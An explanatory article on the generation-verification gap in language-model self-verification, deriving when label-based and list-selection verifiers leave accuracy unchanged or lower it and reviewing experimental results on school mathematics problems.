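# Why some multiple-choice verification setups yield a non-positive generation-verification gap

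## What is the generation-verification gap, and how does a multiple-choice verifier work?

The generation-verification gap is the change in accuracy when a language model rates a set of answers and only the ones it rates well are kept. The model that writes the answers is the generator, and the model that rates them is the verifier. When one model does both, it is called self-verification. If 40% of all the answers are correct and 50% of the kept answers are correct, the gap is ten percentage points.

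*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, measured the gap for 21 models on school mathematics problems and found that it depended on the form of the verdict. Models that wrote a short justification before judging nearly always gained accuracy from the filter. When the same models only chose between "Correct" and "Incorrect", the filter left the accuracy of some of them unchanged or lower at certain settings. Many researchers had expected the gap to be positive because they thought checking an answer was easier than finding one.

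### How a model answers, and why its answers vary

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a number called a logit, uᵢ, for each token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one by dividing each exp(uᵢ) by the sum of exp(uⱼ) over all tokens j. Their example uses the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

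A language model generates text one token at a time, adding each token to the text before choosing the next. Always choosing the most likely token (greedy decoding) produces the same answer every time. Sampling instead chooses each token at random, weighted by probability, and a different token early in a solution changes the context for everything after it. So the same model can solve a word problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

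Two settings control how much the answers vary. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and a value below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps only the likeliest tokens that together hold a share p of the probability. Song and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and p = 0.9, and drew 128 answers to each question. In the toy example, that temperature raises the probability of "all" to about 0.51, and the cut at 0.9 then removes "that". Some variation has to remain, because filtering has no useful effect when all 128 answers are identical.

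Most of the models in the study were base models. A base model has been pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text, but hasn't gone through the later stages of training that teach it to follow instructions or match human preferences. Because it is built to continue text, the experimenter gets an answer by writing a prompt whose natural continuation is an answer, usually after a few worked examples (four in this study). The experimenter gets a verdict in the same way. Song and colleagues chose base models because later training makes the measurement harder to interpret, since some recent models have already been through a round of self-improvement before anyone tests them.

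### Why researchers expected checking to be easier

In computer science, the expectation that verification is easier than generation comes from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. For example, checking a completed sudoku is faster than solving one. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, some of these problems have no fast method of solution. A parallel in psychology is that recalling a name is harder than recognizing it in a list.

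Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, combine these reasons and add one specific to language models. A model gives a verdict by choosing among very few tokens, but it writes an answer by choosing repeatedly from its full vocabulary, and the difficulty compounds at each step. They also describe an aesthetic version of the gap, in which a model prefers a stronger model's writing to its own but cannot match it.

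The computational argument is weaker than it looks. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, an online essay, objects that the intuition comes from thinking about problems in NP, which by definition have easily checked solutions. The solution to an arbitrary question need not be easy to check. The argument from short verdicts is also flawed, because a short verdict can take a lot of work to reach. A model that must judge a long derivation in a single token has, if anything, less room to work than the model that wrote the derivation.

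The gap matters most for self-improvement, where a model usually writes many answers, the same model verifies them, and developers train it on the answers that pass. There is no outside source of truth, so the training signal has to come from the verifier's selection. Under Song and colleagues' bound, one round of training raises accuracy by at least the gap, minus an error term for how imperfectly the new model imitates the filtered answers. If the gap is zero or negative, the bound does not guarantee any improvement. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rely on the same condition but use a majority vote among the model's own answers as the verifier. They expect useful training only as long as the vote yields a positive gap.

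### The definition

Given a question x, the generator f assigns each possible answer y a probability f(y | x). A utility function u(x, y) measures how good the answer is. For questions with a definite solution, u is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The expected utility J(f) is the average of u over randomly drawn questions and answers sampled from f. When u is always 0 or 1, J(f) is the generator's accuracy.

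The verifier g supplies a score, û_g(x, y). The hat marks it as an estimate of the true utility, which g cannot see. A weight function w turns each score into a weight of zero or more. Finally, f[w(û_g)] is the generator's distribution after reweighting. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by its weight, and the results are rescaled so that they add up to one again for each question:

f[w(û_g)](y | x) = f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y)) / Σ_y′ f(y′ | x) · w(û_g(x, y′))

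The gap is the accuracy of the reweighted distribution minus the accuracy of the original:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

In self-verification, f and g are the same model. The most common choice of w gives rejection sampling, where the weight is 1 if the score reaches a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. A softer choice, w(s) = exp(s/β), corresponds to reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from the old model. A smaller β concentrates more of the weight on the highest scores.

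Because the rescaling happens separately for each question, a verifier gains nothing by this measure if it can distinguish hard questions from easy ones but not right from wrong answers to the same question.

The generation-verification gap, as Song and colleagues define it, is also easy to confuse with the verifier's accuracy minus the generator's, which is the sort of quantity Davidson and colleagues define. The two can differ widely. Suppose a generator is right 10% of the time and a verifier marks every answer wrong. The verifier's judgments are 90% accurate, so the difference in accuracy is 80 percentage points. But the verifier gives every answer the same score, so a filter based on its scores can't favor any of them, and the gap in Song and colleagues' sense is zero.

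An absolute gap is hard to compare across models. Song and colleagues give the case of a generator that is already 99% accurate: no verifier could add more than one point, and the few remaining errors are probably subtle. They therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement on that question, and only then averages:

gap_rel(f, g) = average over x of [ (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before) ]

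Here 1 is the highest possible utility. Because the relative gap is calculated for each question before averaging, it can disagree with the gap on whether filtering helped. Suppose filtering lowers accuracy on one question from 90% to 80% and raises it on another from 10% to 40%. The average gap is +10 points, but the relative changes are −1 and +0.33, which average to about −0.33. The two measures disagreed for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model, which had a gap of 0.70 points and a relative gap of −0.35%.

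### Four ways to ask for a verdict

Label verification is the format that Song and colleagues call "Multiple Choice". The prompt tells the model to judge the correctness of a solution and to answer with either "Correct" or "Incorrect". The problem and the proposed solution follow, and the prompt breaks off after the word "Judge:". The experimenter does not need the model to write anything. It is enough to run the network once, look up the probabilities of the two labels as the next token, and compute

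score = P(Correct) / (P(Correct) + P(Incorrect))

If "Correct" has probability 0.30 and "Incorrect" 0.10, the score is 0.75. The other 0.60, spread over the rest of the vocabulary, does not affect the score. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 would also give 0.75, even though the model would then be very unlikely to produce either label. Since both probabilities come from one softmax, the score equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_Correct − u_Incorrect))), which depends only on the difference between the two logits. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) had already used a similar score, P(True), the probability a model gives to the proposition that a sampled answer is correct.

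List selection shows a model several of its own answers and asks it to choose the best one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, gave the model four numbered answers and had it reply with 1, 2, 3 or 4. They then compared the accuracy of the chosen answer with that of an answer picked at random from the same list. The difference is the generation-verification gap for a filter that puts all the weight on one candidate. If the reply named no valid option, they gave the model the score of the worst answer on the list, so formatting errors count against the verifier. Their math prompt asked the model to reason about each candidate before choosing, but their standard trivia prompt did not.

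A tournament starts with 2ʳ answers and compares them in pairs. The verifier picks A or B as the better solution in each pair, and the winners advance until one answer is left after r rounds. Five rounds, for example, reduce 32 answers to one. Answers aren't scored individually, so the number of rounds determines how selective the tournament is, as a cutoff would with scores. Song and colleagues' prompt asks for a brief justification before the preference.

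In reasoned verification, the model writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict, which a program extracts from the text. Song and colleagues tried a binary verdict and a score from 1 to 10, each after a justification of up to 50 words. The score is in principle an average over many possible lines of reasoning, but they sampled only one per answer to save computation. Each answer therefore received a single whole number, and the most common number was 10 for every model they plotted.

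These formats differ in other ways besides whether the model reasons. The label prompt is two sentences long and leaves "correct" undefined. The reasoned prompts specify where to find the final answer and how to treat an answer that lacks the required closing phrase, and they include the instruction to "be critical and verify carefully". The label score is also continuous, while the reasoned verdicts are coarse. A better result from reasoned verification could be partly due to any of these differences, and *Mind the Gap* does not separate their effects.

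### Cutoffs, and a worked example

Rejection sampling needs a rule for how high an answer must score to be kept. A quantile cutoff keeps a fixed share of the answers to each question. A fixed cutoff applies one threshold to all questions, so it may keep every answer to one question and none to another. When it keeps none, the formula for the reweighted distribution divides by zero, so the experimenter needs a convention for handling that question.

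*Mind the Gap* uses "top 0.8" to mean a cutoff at the 0.8 quantile, which keeps the highest-scoring fifth of answers, or about 26 out of 128. One table in the appendix labels the same kind of result "top 0.2".

Suppose a model is asked ten times, "Nina buys 3 boxes of 12 eggs and drops 5 eggs. How many are left unbroken?" The answer is 31, and the model gets it right four times, so its accuracy before filtering is 40%. Three imaginary verifiers score the answers as follows, with each verifier's five highest scores in bold.

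| Answer | Correct? | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | yes | **0.95** | **0.90** | 0.70 |
| 31 | yes | **0.91** | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| 31 | yes | **0.84** | **0.83** | **0.88** |
| 31 | yes | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| 41 | no | **0.88** | **0.87** | **0.93** |
| 41 | no | **0.76** | 0.52 | **0.91** |
| 36 | no | 0.66 | **0.82** | **0.86** |
| 36 | no | 0.61 | **0.81** | **0.83** |
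| 10 | no | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 26 | no | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The four correct answers get different scores because the verifier sees the whole solution, and the wording of the solutions differs. With a quantile cutoff that keeps the top half:

- Verifier A keeps three correct answers out of five. Accuracy rises to 60%, and the gap is +20 points. The room for improvement was 60 points, so the relative gap on this question is 0.33.
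- Verifier B keeps two out of five. Accuracy stays at 40% and the gap is zero, although the filter has thrown away half the data.
- Verifier C keeps one out of five. Accuracy falls to 20%, for a gap of −20 points and a relative gap of −0.33. It likes the answers 41 and 36 better than most of the correct ones.

With a fixed cutoff of 0.8, A keeps four answers, three of them correct, and its gap becomes +35 points. B and C keep the same five answers as before. With a fixed cutoff of 0.5, C no longer does any harm because B and C both keep all ten answers, which makes their gaps exactly zero.

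List selection keeps only the top answer, so the result for a single question is all or nothing. B happens to rank a correct answer first and would score +60 points here. A verifier can be judged only by its average over many questions.

Results that pool answers across questions need more careful interpretation. Kadavath and colleagues report how accuracy changes when they count only the questions whose sampled answer had a P(True) above 0.5. Accuracy can increase simply because the threshold removes hard questions, an increase that would not count toward the gap.

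### Multiple-choice verdicts and multiple-choice exams

"Multiple choice" is also the name of an exam format, which *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes as a question with one correct option and several incorrect ones called distractors. In that format the task itself has options, whereas in label verification only the verdict does. The mathematics problems in Song and colleagues' study were open questions. The generator wrote out full solutions, and the two options appeared only when the verifier judged them. A model could also do the reverse, answering an exam question with a letter and then checking its choice by reasoning at length.

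List selection looks most like an exam, but an exam guarantees a correct option, while here the options are the model's own attempts and may all be wrong. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, took wrong answers that models had written freely and gave them back to the same models as distractors. All the reasoning models rejected their own wrong answers. This result is encouraging and goes against findings from around 2024, but picking out an answer from a list known to contain a correct one is easier than judging a single answer alone.

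The options in a multiple-choice exam can also reveal the correct answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that a small model trained to pick the right option without seeing the question still reached high accuracy on popular benchmarks. A high score on a multiple-choice exam is therefore poor evidence that a model can tell its own right answers from its wrong ones.

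## When is the gap zero, and when is it negative?

A filter raises accuracy on a question only if it gives correct answers to that question more weight, on average, than wrong ones. This follows algebraically from the definition of the gap and holds for any form of verdict.

### The gap as a covariance

Take a single question. Let u be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, let w be the weight that the filter gives an answer, and let E[·] stand for an average over the generator's answers. Accuracy is E[u] before filtering and E[wu] / E[w] afterwards. The difference is

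gap = E[wu] / E[w] − E[u] = (E[wu] − E[w]·E[u]) / E[w] = Cov(w, u) / E[w]

Cov(w, u), the covariance of weight and correctness, is positive if correct answers tend to have higher weights and negative if wrong answers do. The average weight E[w] cannot be negative, so the gap has the same sign as the covariance. In the egg example, Verifier A kept three of the four correct answers and two of the six wrong ones, so E[wu] = 0.3, E[w] = 0.5 and E[u] = 0.4. The covariance is therefore 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, and the gap is 0.1 / 0.5, the same 20 points as before.

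The gap depends on the weight each answer receives, which can differ from its score. Verifier B gave correct answers an average score of 0.723 and wrong ones 0.707, so its scores were slightly correlated with correctness. Keeping only the top-scoring half of the answers lost this information, because the cutoff happened to pass half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. Using B's scores directly as weights would have raised accuracy from 40% to 40.5%.

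With a quantile cutoff or list selection, an answer's weight also depends on which other answers are in the batch. The identity still holds if w is the answer's average weight over all the batches it might appear in, because the filter keeps the same number of answers from each batch.

Song and colleagues point out that the gap must be positive if weight and correctness are positively correlated on every question. The reverse is not true, because the overall gap is an average across questions. It can be positive even if the filter lowers accuracy on some questions, and it can be zero because gains and losses cancel.

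A negative covariance still carries information. If a verifier reliably rates wrong answers higher than correct ones, keeping the answers it rejects would raise accuracy. It is hard to know when a verifier does this, and Song and colleagues suggest using a small set of labeled answers to tune the direction and strength of the weights.

### Verifiers that accept or reject

For a verifier that simply accepts or rejects, w is 1 or 0, and the gap on a question depends on three numbers. They are the generator's accuracy p, the true positive rate t (the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts) and the false positive rate φ (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). Accepted correct answers are a fraction tp of all answers, and accepted wrong ones a fraction φ(1 − p). Substituting E[wu] = tp and E[w] = tp + φ(1 − p) into the identity gives

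gap = p(1 − p)(t − φ) / (tp + φ(1 − p))

Verifier C accepted one of four correct answers and four of six wrong ones, so t = 0.25, φ = 0.67 and p = 0.4, and the formula gives a gap of −20 points. The formula also works for soft weights if t and φ are the average weights of correct and wrong answers. Dividing the gap by 1 − p gives the relative gap on the question, which has the same sign but is undefined when every answer is already correct.

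The factor p(1 − p) makes the gap zero when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, because filtering them cannot change the accuracy. This is common. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved 44 of 128 competition mathematics problems. Even a perfect verifier cannot improve a batch with no correct answer, so such questions pull the average gap towards zero.

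The gap is also zero when t = φ. This is true of a verifier that accepts every answer (t = φ = 1) and of one that accepts a random 70% or 5% of answers. A preference for the label "Correct" that affects all answers to a question equally therefore cannot make the gap negative by itself.

Only t < φ makes the gap negative. The verifier must accept a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones, so it does worse than chance at telling them apart. Leniency or a high false positive rate alone is not enough. A verifier that accepts 90% of wrong answers still has a positive gap if it accepts 95% of correct ones.

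Filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer, p / (1 − p), by t / φ, the ratio of the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers. If it accepts correct answers at twice the rate of wrong ones, accuracy rises from 90% to 94.7% on an easy question and from 10% to 18.2% on a hard one. If it accepts them at half the rate, accuracy falls from 90% to 81.8% and from 10% to 5.3%. Filtering can raise accuracy by at most 1 − p and lower it by at most p, so with a strong generator the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain.

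Measured gaps will rarely be exactly zero, even when t = φ. Song and colleagues kept about 26 of 128 answers to each of 1,320 school mathematics questions. If half the answers to each question were correct and the verifier scored them at random, the accuracy of the kept answers would typically differ from 50% by about 9 points on a single question, and by about a quarter of a point when averaged over all the questions. So an uninformative verifier might produce a measured gap of −0.2 points, but a gap of −5 points would need some other explanation.

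### The sign can depend on the cutoff

When the verdict is a score, each cutoff has its own t and φ. Plotting t against φ for every cutoff gives the verifier's ROC curve, and the gap is negative wherever the curve falls below the diagonal t = φ. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that the shape of this curve determines the accuracy on each question of both rejection sampling and best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers.

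A verifier can be good over most of its range and bad at the top. Suppose half the answers to a question are correct and the scores fall into three bands:

| Score | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 10% |
| Middle | 78% | 20% |
| Low | 20% | 70% |

Accepting everything in the high and middle bands gives t = 0.8 and φ = 0.3, and accuracy rises from 50% to 73%. Accepting only the high band gives t = 0.02 and φ = 0.1, and accuracy falls to 17%. Best-of-N goes from raising accuracy to lowering it as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer from the high band. With ties broken at random, Iyengar's formula for this kind of selection gives an accuracy of 63% for N = 4, 40% for N = 16 and 17% for N = 128. The same verifier therefore has gaps of +13, −10 and −33 points, respectively.

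Extrapolating from small batches is therefore risky. Dorner and colleagues show that results with little computation cannot, in general, be used to predict either method's accuracy with a lot of computation.

The boundary at t = φ also appears in a model of training. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyzed reinforcement learning in which the training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward for answers to the same question. The direction of learning depended on J = t − φ, known as Youden's index. In their equations, the share of wrong answers shrinks if J is positive, stays constant if J is zero, and grows until wrong answers dominate if J is negative. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. Because they added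 the noise themselves, the experiment supports the threshold but does not show that real verifiers fall below it.

### High accuracy without a gap

On one question, the verifier's own accuracy is pt + (1 − p)(1 − φ), the share of its verdicts that are right. As with the verifier that marks every answer wrong, this number can be high when the gap is zero. It can also be high when the gap is negative, and low when the gap is as large as possible. Take a question that the generator gets right 90% of the time:

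- A verifier that accepts every wrong answer and 95% of the correct ones is 85.5% accurate, and its gap is −0.5 points.
- A verifier that rejects every wrong answer and 90% of the correct ones is only 19% accurate. Its gap is +10 points, the most that is possible here, because every answer it keeps is correct.

Davidson and colleagues deal with part of this problem by subtracting the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict from the verifier's accuracy. If one candidate in ten is wrong, a verifier must be more than 90% accurate to score above zero. On a single question, a score above zero guarantees t > φ, and so a positive gap. But this test is stricter than necessary, as the 19% verifier shows. The gap on a single question is positive exactly when balanced accuracy, the average of t and 1 − φ, exceeds one half.

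The analysis above applies to a single question. Researchers usually report accuracy, t and φ for a whole benchmark, and at that level t > φ is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive gap.

### Why pooling questions can change the sign

Suppose a benchmark has two equally common questions. The generator gets the easy one right 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 50%. The table gives three hypothetical verifiers. Pooled precision is the share of accepted answers, across both questions, that are correct.

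| Verifier | Easy question | Hard question | Gap | Pooled precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | t = φ = 1 | t = φ = 0.2 | 0 | 77% |
| E | t = 0.2, φ = 0.1 | t = 1, φ = 0.9 | +2.9 points | 25% |
| F | t = 0.8, φ = 0.4 | t = 0.8, φ = 0.4 | +6.5 points | 67% |

Verifier D accepts every answer to the easy question and a random fifth of the answers to the hard one. Within each question, its decisions don't depend on whether an answer is correct. Out of every 100 answers to each question, it accepts 90 correct and 10 wrong answers to the easy question, and 2 correct and 18 wrong answers to the hard one. So 92 of the 120 accepted answers, or about 77%, are correct. This is higher than 50% only because more of the accepted answers are to the easy question.

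E raises accuracy on both questions, from 90% to 94.7% on the easy one and from 10% to 11.0% on the hard one. But it accepts only 19 answers to the easy question and 91 to the hard one, so only 28 of the 110 accepted answers, about 25%, are correct. Anyone who looked only at this pooled figure would conclude that E does serious harm.

The covariance identity, applied a second time, accounts for the difference. Let a be the share of answers that the verifier accepts on a question, and let the averages now run over questions:

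pooled precision − accuracy = E[a · gap] / E[a] + Cov(a, p) / E[a]

The first term averages the gaps on individual questions, giving more weight to questions with more accepted answers. The second is positive if the verifier accepts more answers on questions that the generator answers correctly more often, and it does not depend on how the verifier chooses among answers to the same question. For D the first term is zero and the second is +27 points, while for E they are about +2 and −26 points.

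D's verdicts are also right 82% of the time, against 50% for a verifier that always gives the same verdict. Subtracting the constant verifier's score therefore does not rule out a verifier like D when one pools a model's own answers.

Sign changes like these occur only when t and φ vary between questions. F has the same rates on both, and its pooled figure has the right sign but is much too large, at +17 points against a gap of 6.5. A verifier with equal rates everywhere and t > φ accepts more answers on easy questions only because more of them are correct. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses a model of this type, in which the verifier's error rates are the same for easy and hard tasks but its chance of rejecting an answer differs.

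The error rates are also unequal in practice. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models as verifiers on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems, and had them reason in writing before each verdict. The verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty. This pattern and the larger number of correct answers on easy problems both raise the pooled figure above the gap.

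Iyengar measured the error that pooling can cause in a related calculation. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, taking a majority vote over nine verdicts per answer instead of a single verdict raised accuracy by 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from. Forecasting this gain from true and false positive rates pooled across questions gave 10.0 points, while using each question's own rates gave 4.6. These figures measure the benefit of extra verdicts rather than the generation-verification gap, but pooling causes the same kind of error in the table.

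A positive average can also hide problems on particular tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined weak but realistic software tests as a source of reward and found no runaway growth of wrong programs, as the theory predicts when t exceeds φ overall. Yet close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, and these cases were concentrated on certain tasks.

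With a quantile cutoff, a does not vary between questions, so the second term is zero and the pooled figure equals the gap. With a fixed cutoff, a can vary, and the pooled figure can then differ from the gap.

### Verifier gain and its test against resampling

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the pooled quantity verifier gain. It is the precision of the accepted answers over the whole dataset minus the generator's accuracy:

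verifier gain = PT / (PT + (1 − P)Φ) − P

P, T and Φ are the accuracy, true positive rate and false positive rate for the whole dataset. The formula is the earlier one with these pooled rates in place of the rates for one question. Verifier gain takes less compute to measure than the gap because it needs only one round of verdicts and as few as one answer per question, while the gap requires several answers to every question.

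Lu and colleagues intend verifier gain to predict the improvement from generating answers until the verifier accepts one. To test this, they paired each of 12 models as a generator with each of the same 12 as a verifier, for 144 pairs, and ran the procedure on nine datasets. The generator had up to ten attempts per problem, and if the verifier rejected them all, the last one counted. Verifier gain correlated considerably more strongly with the actual improvement when the generator had ten attempts than when it had three. They take this as a sign that verifier gain describes the limit of unlimited attempts.

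On a single question, verifier gain equals the improvement from resampling with enough attempts, because the accuracy of the accepted answer is then the precision on that question. This need not hold for a dataset. Resampling returns one answer to every question, however many attempts that takes, so in the limit each question counts equally and the improvement is the generation-verification gap. With Verifier D, resampling would leave accuracy at 50%, although verifier gain is 27 points. With Verifier E and ten attempts, accuracy would rise by about 2.5 points, although verifier gain is −25 points. The result for Verifier E also contradicts the description of verifier gain as a bound on the improvement from resampling.

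The experiment is compatible with these counterexamples. Each data point in the test was a pair of models averaged over all the datasets, and the correlation measured whether verifier gain and the actual improvement rose and fell together. It would still be perfect if verifier gain were three times the actual improvement for every pair. The test is good evidence that verifier gain can rank pairs of models like those Lu and colleagues used, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the improvement, and weaker still about whether a value near zero has the right sign.

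Zhou and colleagues' verification gain has a similar name but is a different quantity. They calculate precision for each question and then average across questions, so their gain equals the gap for an accept/reject verifier, except when the verifier accepts nothing.

### When the verifier accepts nothing

The sign of the reported average gap can depend on the convention for questions on which the verifier rejects every answer. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard question, a verifier might accept a random selection of answers to the easy question and none to the hard one. This verifier cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and unfiltered accuracy is 50%.

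| Treatment of the hard question | Accuracy after filtering | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | 45% | −5 points |
| Drop it | 90% | +40 points |
| Keep the unfiltered answers | 50% | 0 |

All three conventions are in use. Iyengar counts an empty selection as a failure, which suits a system that has to deliver an answer. Verifier gain drops a question with no accepted answers, because it averages only over accepted answers. The training procedure of Song and colleagues also drops it, because it collects the accepted answers to all questions into one dataset. Zhou and colleagues use the generator's unfiltered pass rate instead. The last-attempt rule in the resampling test is another variant. It gives 50% here, but for a verifier with t > φ it does slightly worse than the unfiltered answers, because a rejected answer is less likely than average to be correct.

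Dropping questions is harmless if we also exclude them from the accuracy before filtering. In the example, both accuracies would then be 90%. The error comes from comparing accuracy on the surviving questions with accuracy on the full set.

Counting empty selections as wrong has a less obvious effect. For N attempts at one question, Iyengar derives

success = (precision of accepted answers) × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

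where a is again the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and the second factor is the chance that it accepts at least one. With a single attempt, this reduces to tp, which can never exceed p. So under this convention no verifier, however good, can have a positive gap on one attempt. With four attempts, a verifier that accepts a random 20% finds something to accept only 59% of the time, and a generator with 50% accuracy falls to about 30%. By the definition in terms of covariance, that verifier's gap is zero.

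In one of the real cases in Iyengar's data, the verifier looks harmful for this reason. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a language model judged proposed repairs by its probability of answering "yes". When the coding agent had one attempt, a fixed cutoff of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected about 23% of the correct repairs and the agent had no other repair to submit. This loss doesn't show whether t was below φ. A planning method that chose the cutoff from predicted success used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient cutoff for two and a stricter one for four or more.

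More samples reduce the problem but do not remove it. If a verifier accepts 5% of the answers to a question, it will almost never reject all of 128. If it accepts 1%, it will reject all 128 about 28% of the time, and some verifiers accept nothing on certain tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents, found that such verifiers caused most false rejections. In one batch of 222 verifiers, about a third rejected every test case for their task, and these accounted for more than 93% of the correct work that the batch rejected. Those verifiers are programs, so the figures do not carry over to a choice between "Correct" and "Incorrect", but they show that rejections can cluster by task. When they do, the average acceptance rate is a poor guide to how many questions will have no accepted answers.

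## Which multiple-choice setups gave a non-positive gap in experiments?

The evidence comes mainly from two 2024 studies. In one, label verification gave some base models a zero or negative gap on mathematics problems. In the other, list selection from four answers usually did about as well as a random pick, and clearly worse for a few models. The sign of the gap varied between models in both studies, and in the first it often also changed with the cutoff.

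### Label verification on school mathematics

Song and colleagues ran their main test on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems like the egg example. They used 21 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 solutions to each of 1,320 questions and judged every solution once. A second judgment might have changed a reasoned verdict, but not a label score, because label scores involve no random sampling.

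The table shows gaps in percentage points for nine of the models. The number in each name is the parameter count in billions. "Top 30%" and "Top 20%" are quantile cutoffs, "Reasoned" is the binary verdict after a short justification, and the tournament has five rounds.

| Model | Accuracy | Label, top 30% | Label, top 20% | Label, fixed 0.7 | Label, fixed 0.8 | Reasoned | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
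| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −0.62 | −1.42 | −2.27 | −3.68 | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | +7.18 | +7.42 | +3.68 | +6.13 | +4.07 | +3.59 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −2.04 | −5.61 | +2.36 | −1.06 | +1.79 | +3.16 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | 70.3% | −0.22 | −1.98 | +1.72 | +1.06 | +3.07 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | +4.84 | +4.75 | +2.00 | +3.95 | +3.55 | +6.40 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | +4.59 | +3.39 | +3.81 | −6.59 | +0.21 | +0.32 |
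| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | +2.33 | +2.20 | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.16 | +0.99 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 49.3% | +4.68 | +4.57 | −2.25 | −0.24 | +3.37 | +4.78 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 61.0% | +7.74 | +7.50 | +5.61 | +5.73 | +2.32 | +7.83 |

Testing 21 models at four label cutoffs gave 84 results. With label verification, the gap was negative in 16 of them, 0.00 in two, and positive in the other 66. The 18 non-positive results came from ten models.

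With quantile cutoffs, only the 0.5B, 14B and 32B Qwen-1.5 models lost accuracy. Size alone can't be the reason, since the 7B and 72B versions gained 7.42 and 4.75 points at the top-20% cutoff with the same prompt. Every model from another family gained at both quantile cutoffs.

The most striking case is Qwen-1.5 14B, which lost 2.04 points with the top 30% and 5.61 with the top 20%. With a fixed cutoff, it gained 2.36 points at 0.7 but lost accuracy at 0.8. The stricter setting gave the worse result for each type of cutoff, as it also did for the 0.5B and the 32B. A verifier would behave this way if its highest scores went disproportionately to wrong answers while its other scores were still informative, as in the earlier example with three score bands. This explanation is an inference from the numbers that Song and colleagues did not test.

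Llama-3.1 8B shows the reverse pattern. It gained more than 4.5 points at both quantile cutoffs and lost 2.25 and 0.24 points at the fixed ones. The quantile gaps could be positive only if its scores separated right from wrong answers to the same question, so the losses came from using one threshold for all questions. Qwen-2 0.5B is even more sensitive to the cutoff, with a gap of +3.81 at a fixed cutoff of 0.7 and −6.59 at 0.8. Only Qwen-1.5 0.5B had a negative gap at all four label cutoffs.

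Song and colleagues probably left accuracy unchanged on questions where a fixed cutoff accepted no answers. Llama-2 7B has a gap of +0.10 at a cutoff of 0.7 and 0.00 at 0.8. If the gap at 0.8 were zero because nearly every answer scored above 0.8, the gap at 0.7 should be zero too. Unless gains and losses happened to cancel, the likelier explanation is that hardly any answers reached 0.8. Counting the empty questions as failures would then have produced a gap near −11.6 points, the model's whole accuracy. If so, empty questions do not explain the −6.59 for Qwen-2 0.5B, and on the questions where some answers did reach 0.8, those answers must have been wrong unusually often.

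### How much of this could be noise?

Some of these gaps are too small to take seriously. A rough test needs the spread (the standard deviation) of the gap from one question to the next. Suppose it is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The standard error of an average over 1,320 questions is then

0.2 / √1,320 ≈ 0.0055

or about 0.55 points. A measured gap will usually lie within two standard errors, here 1.1 points, of the value that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. The −0.22 for Qwen-1.5 32B is less than half a standard error from zero, so it is compatible with no effect and even with a small gain. The −5.61 for the 14B is about ten standard errors below zero.

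The 0.2 is an assumption. It is larger than the 0.09 or so that random scoring would produce, because a real verifier helps on some questions and hurts on others. Song and colleagues observed an especially wide spread with label verification, which pushed accuracy towards 0% or 100%, whereas reasoned verification tended to improve it slightly on most questions.

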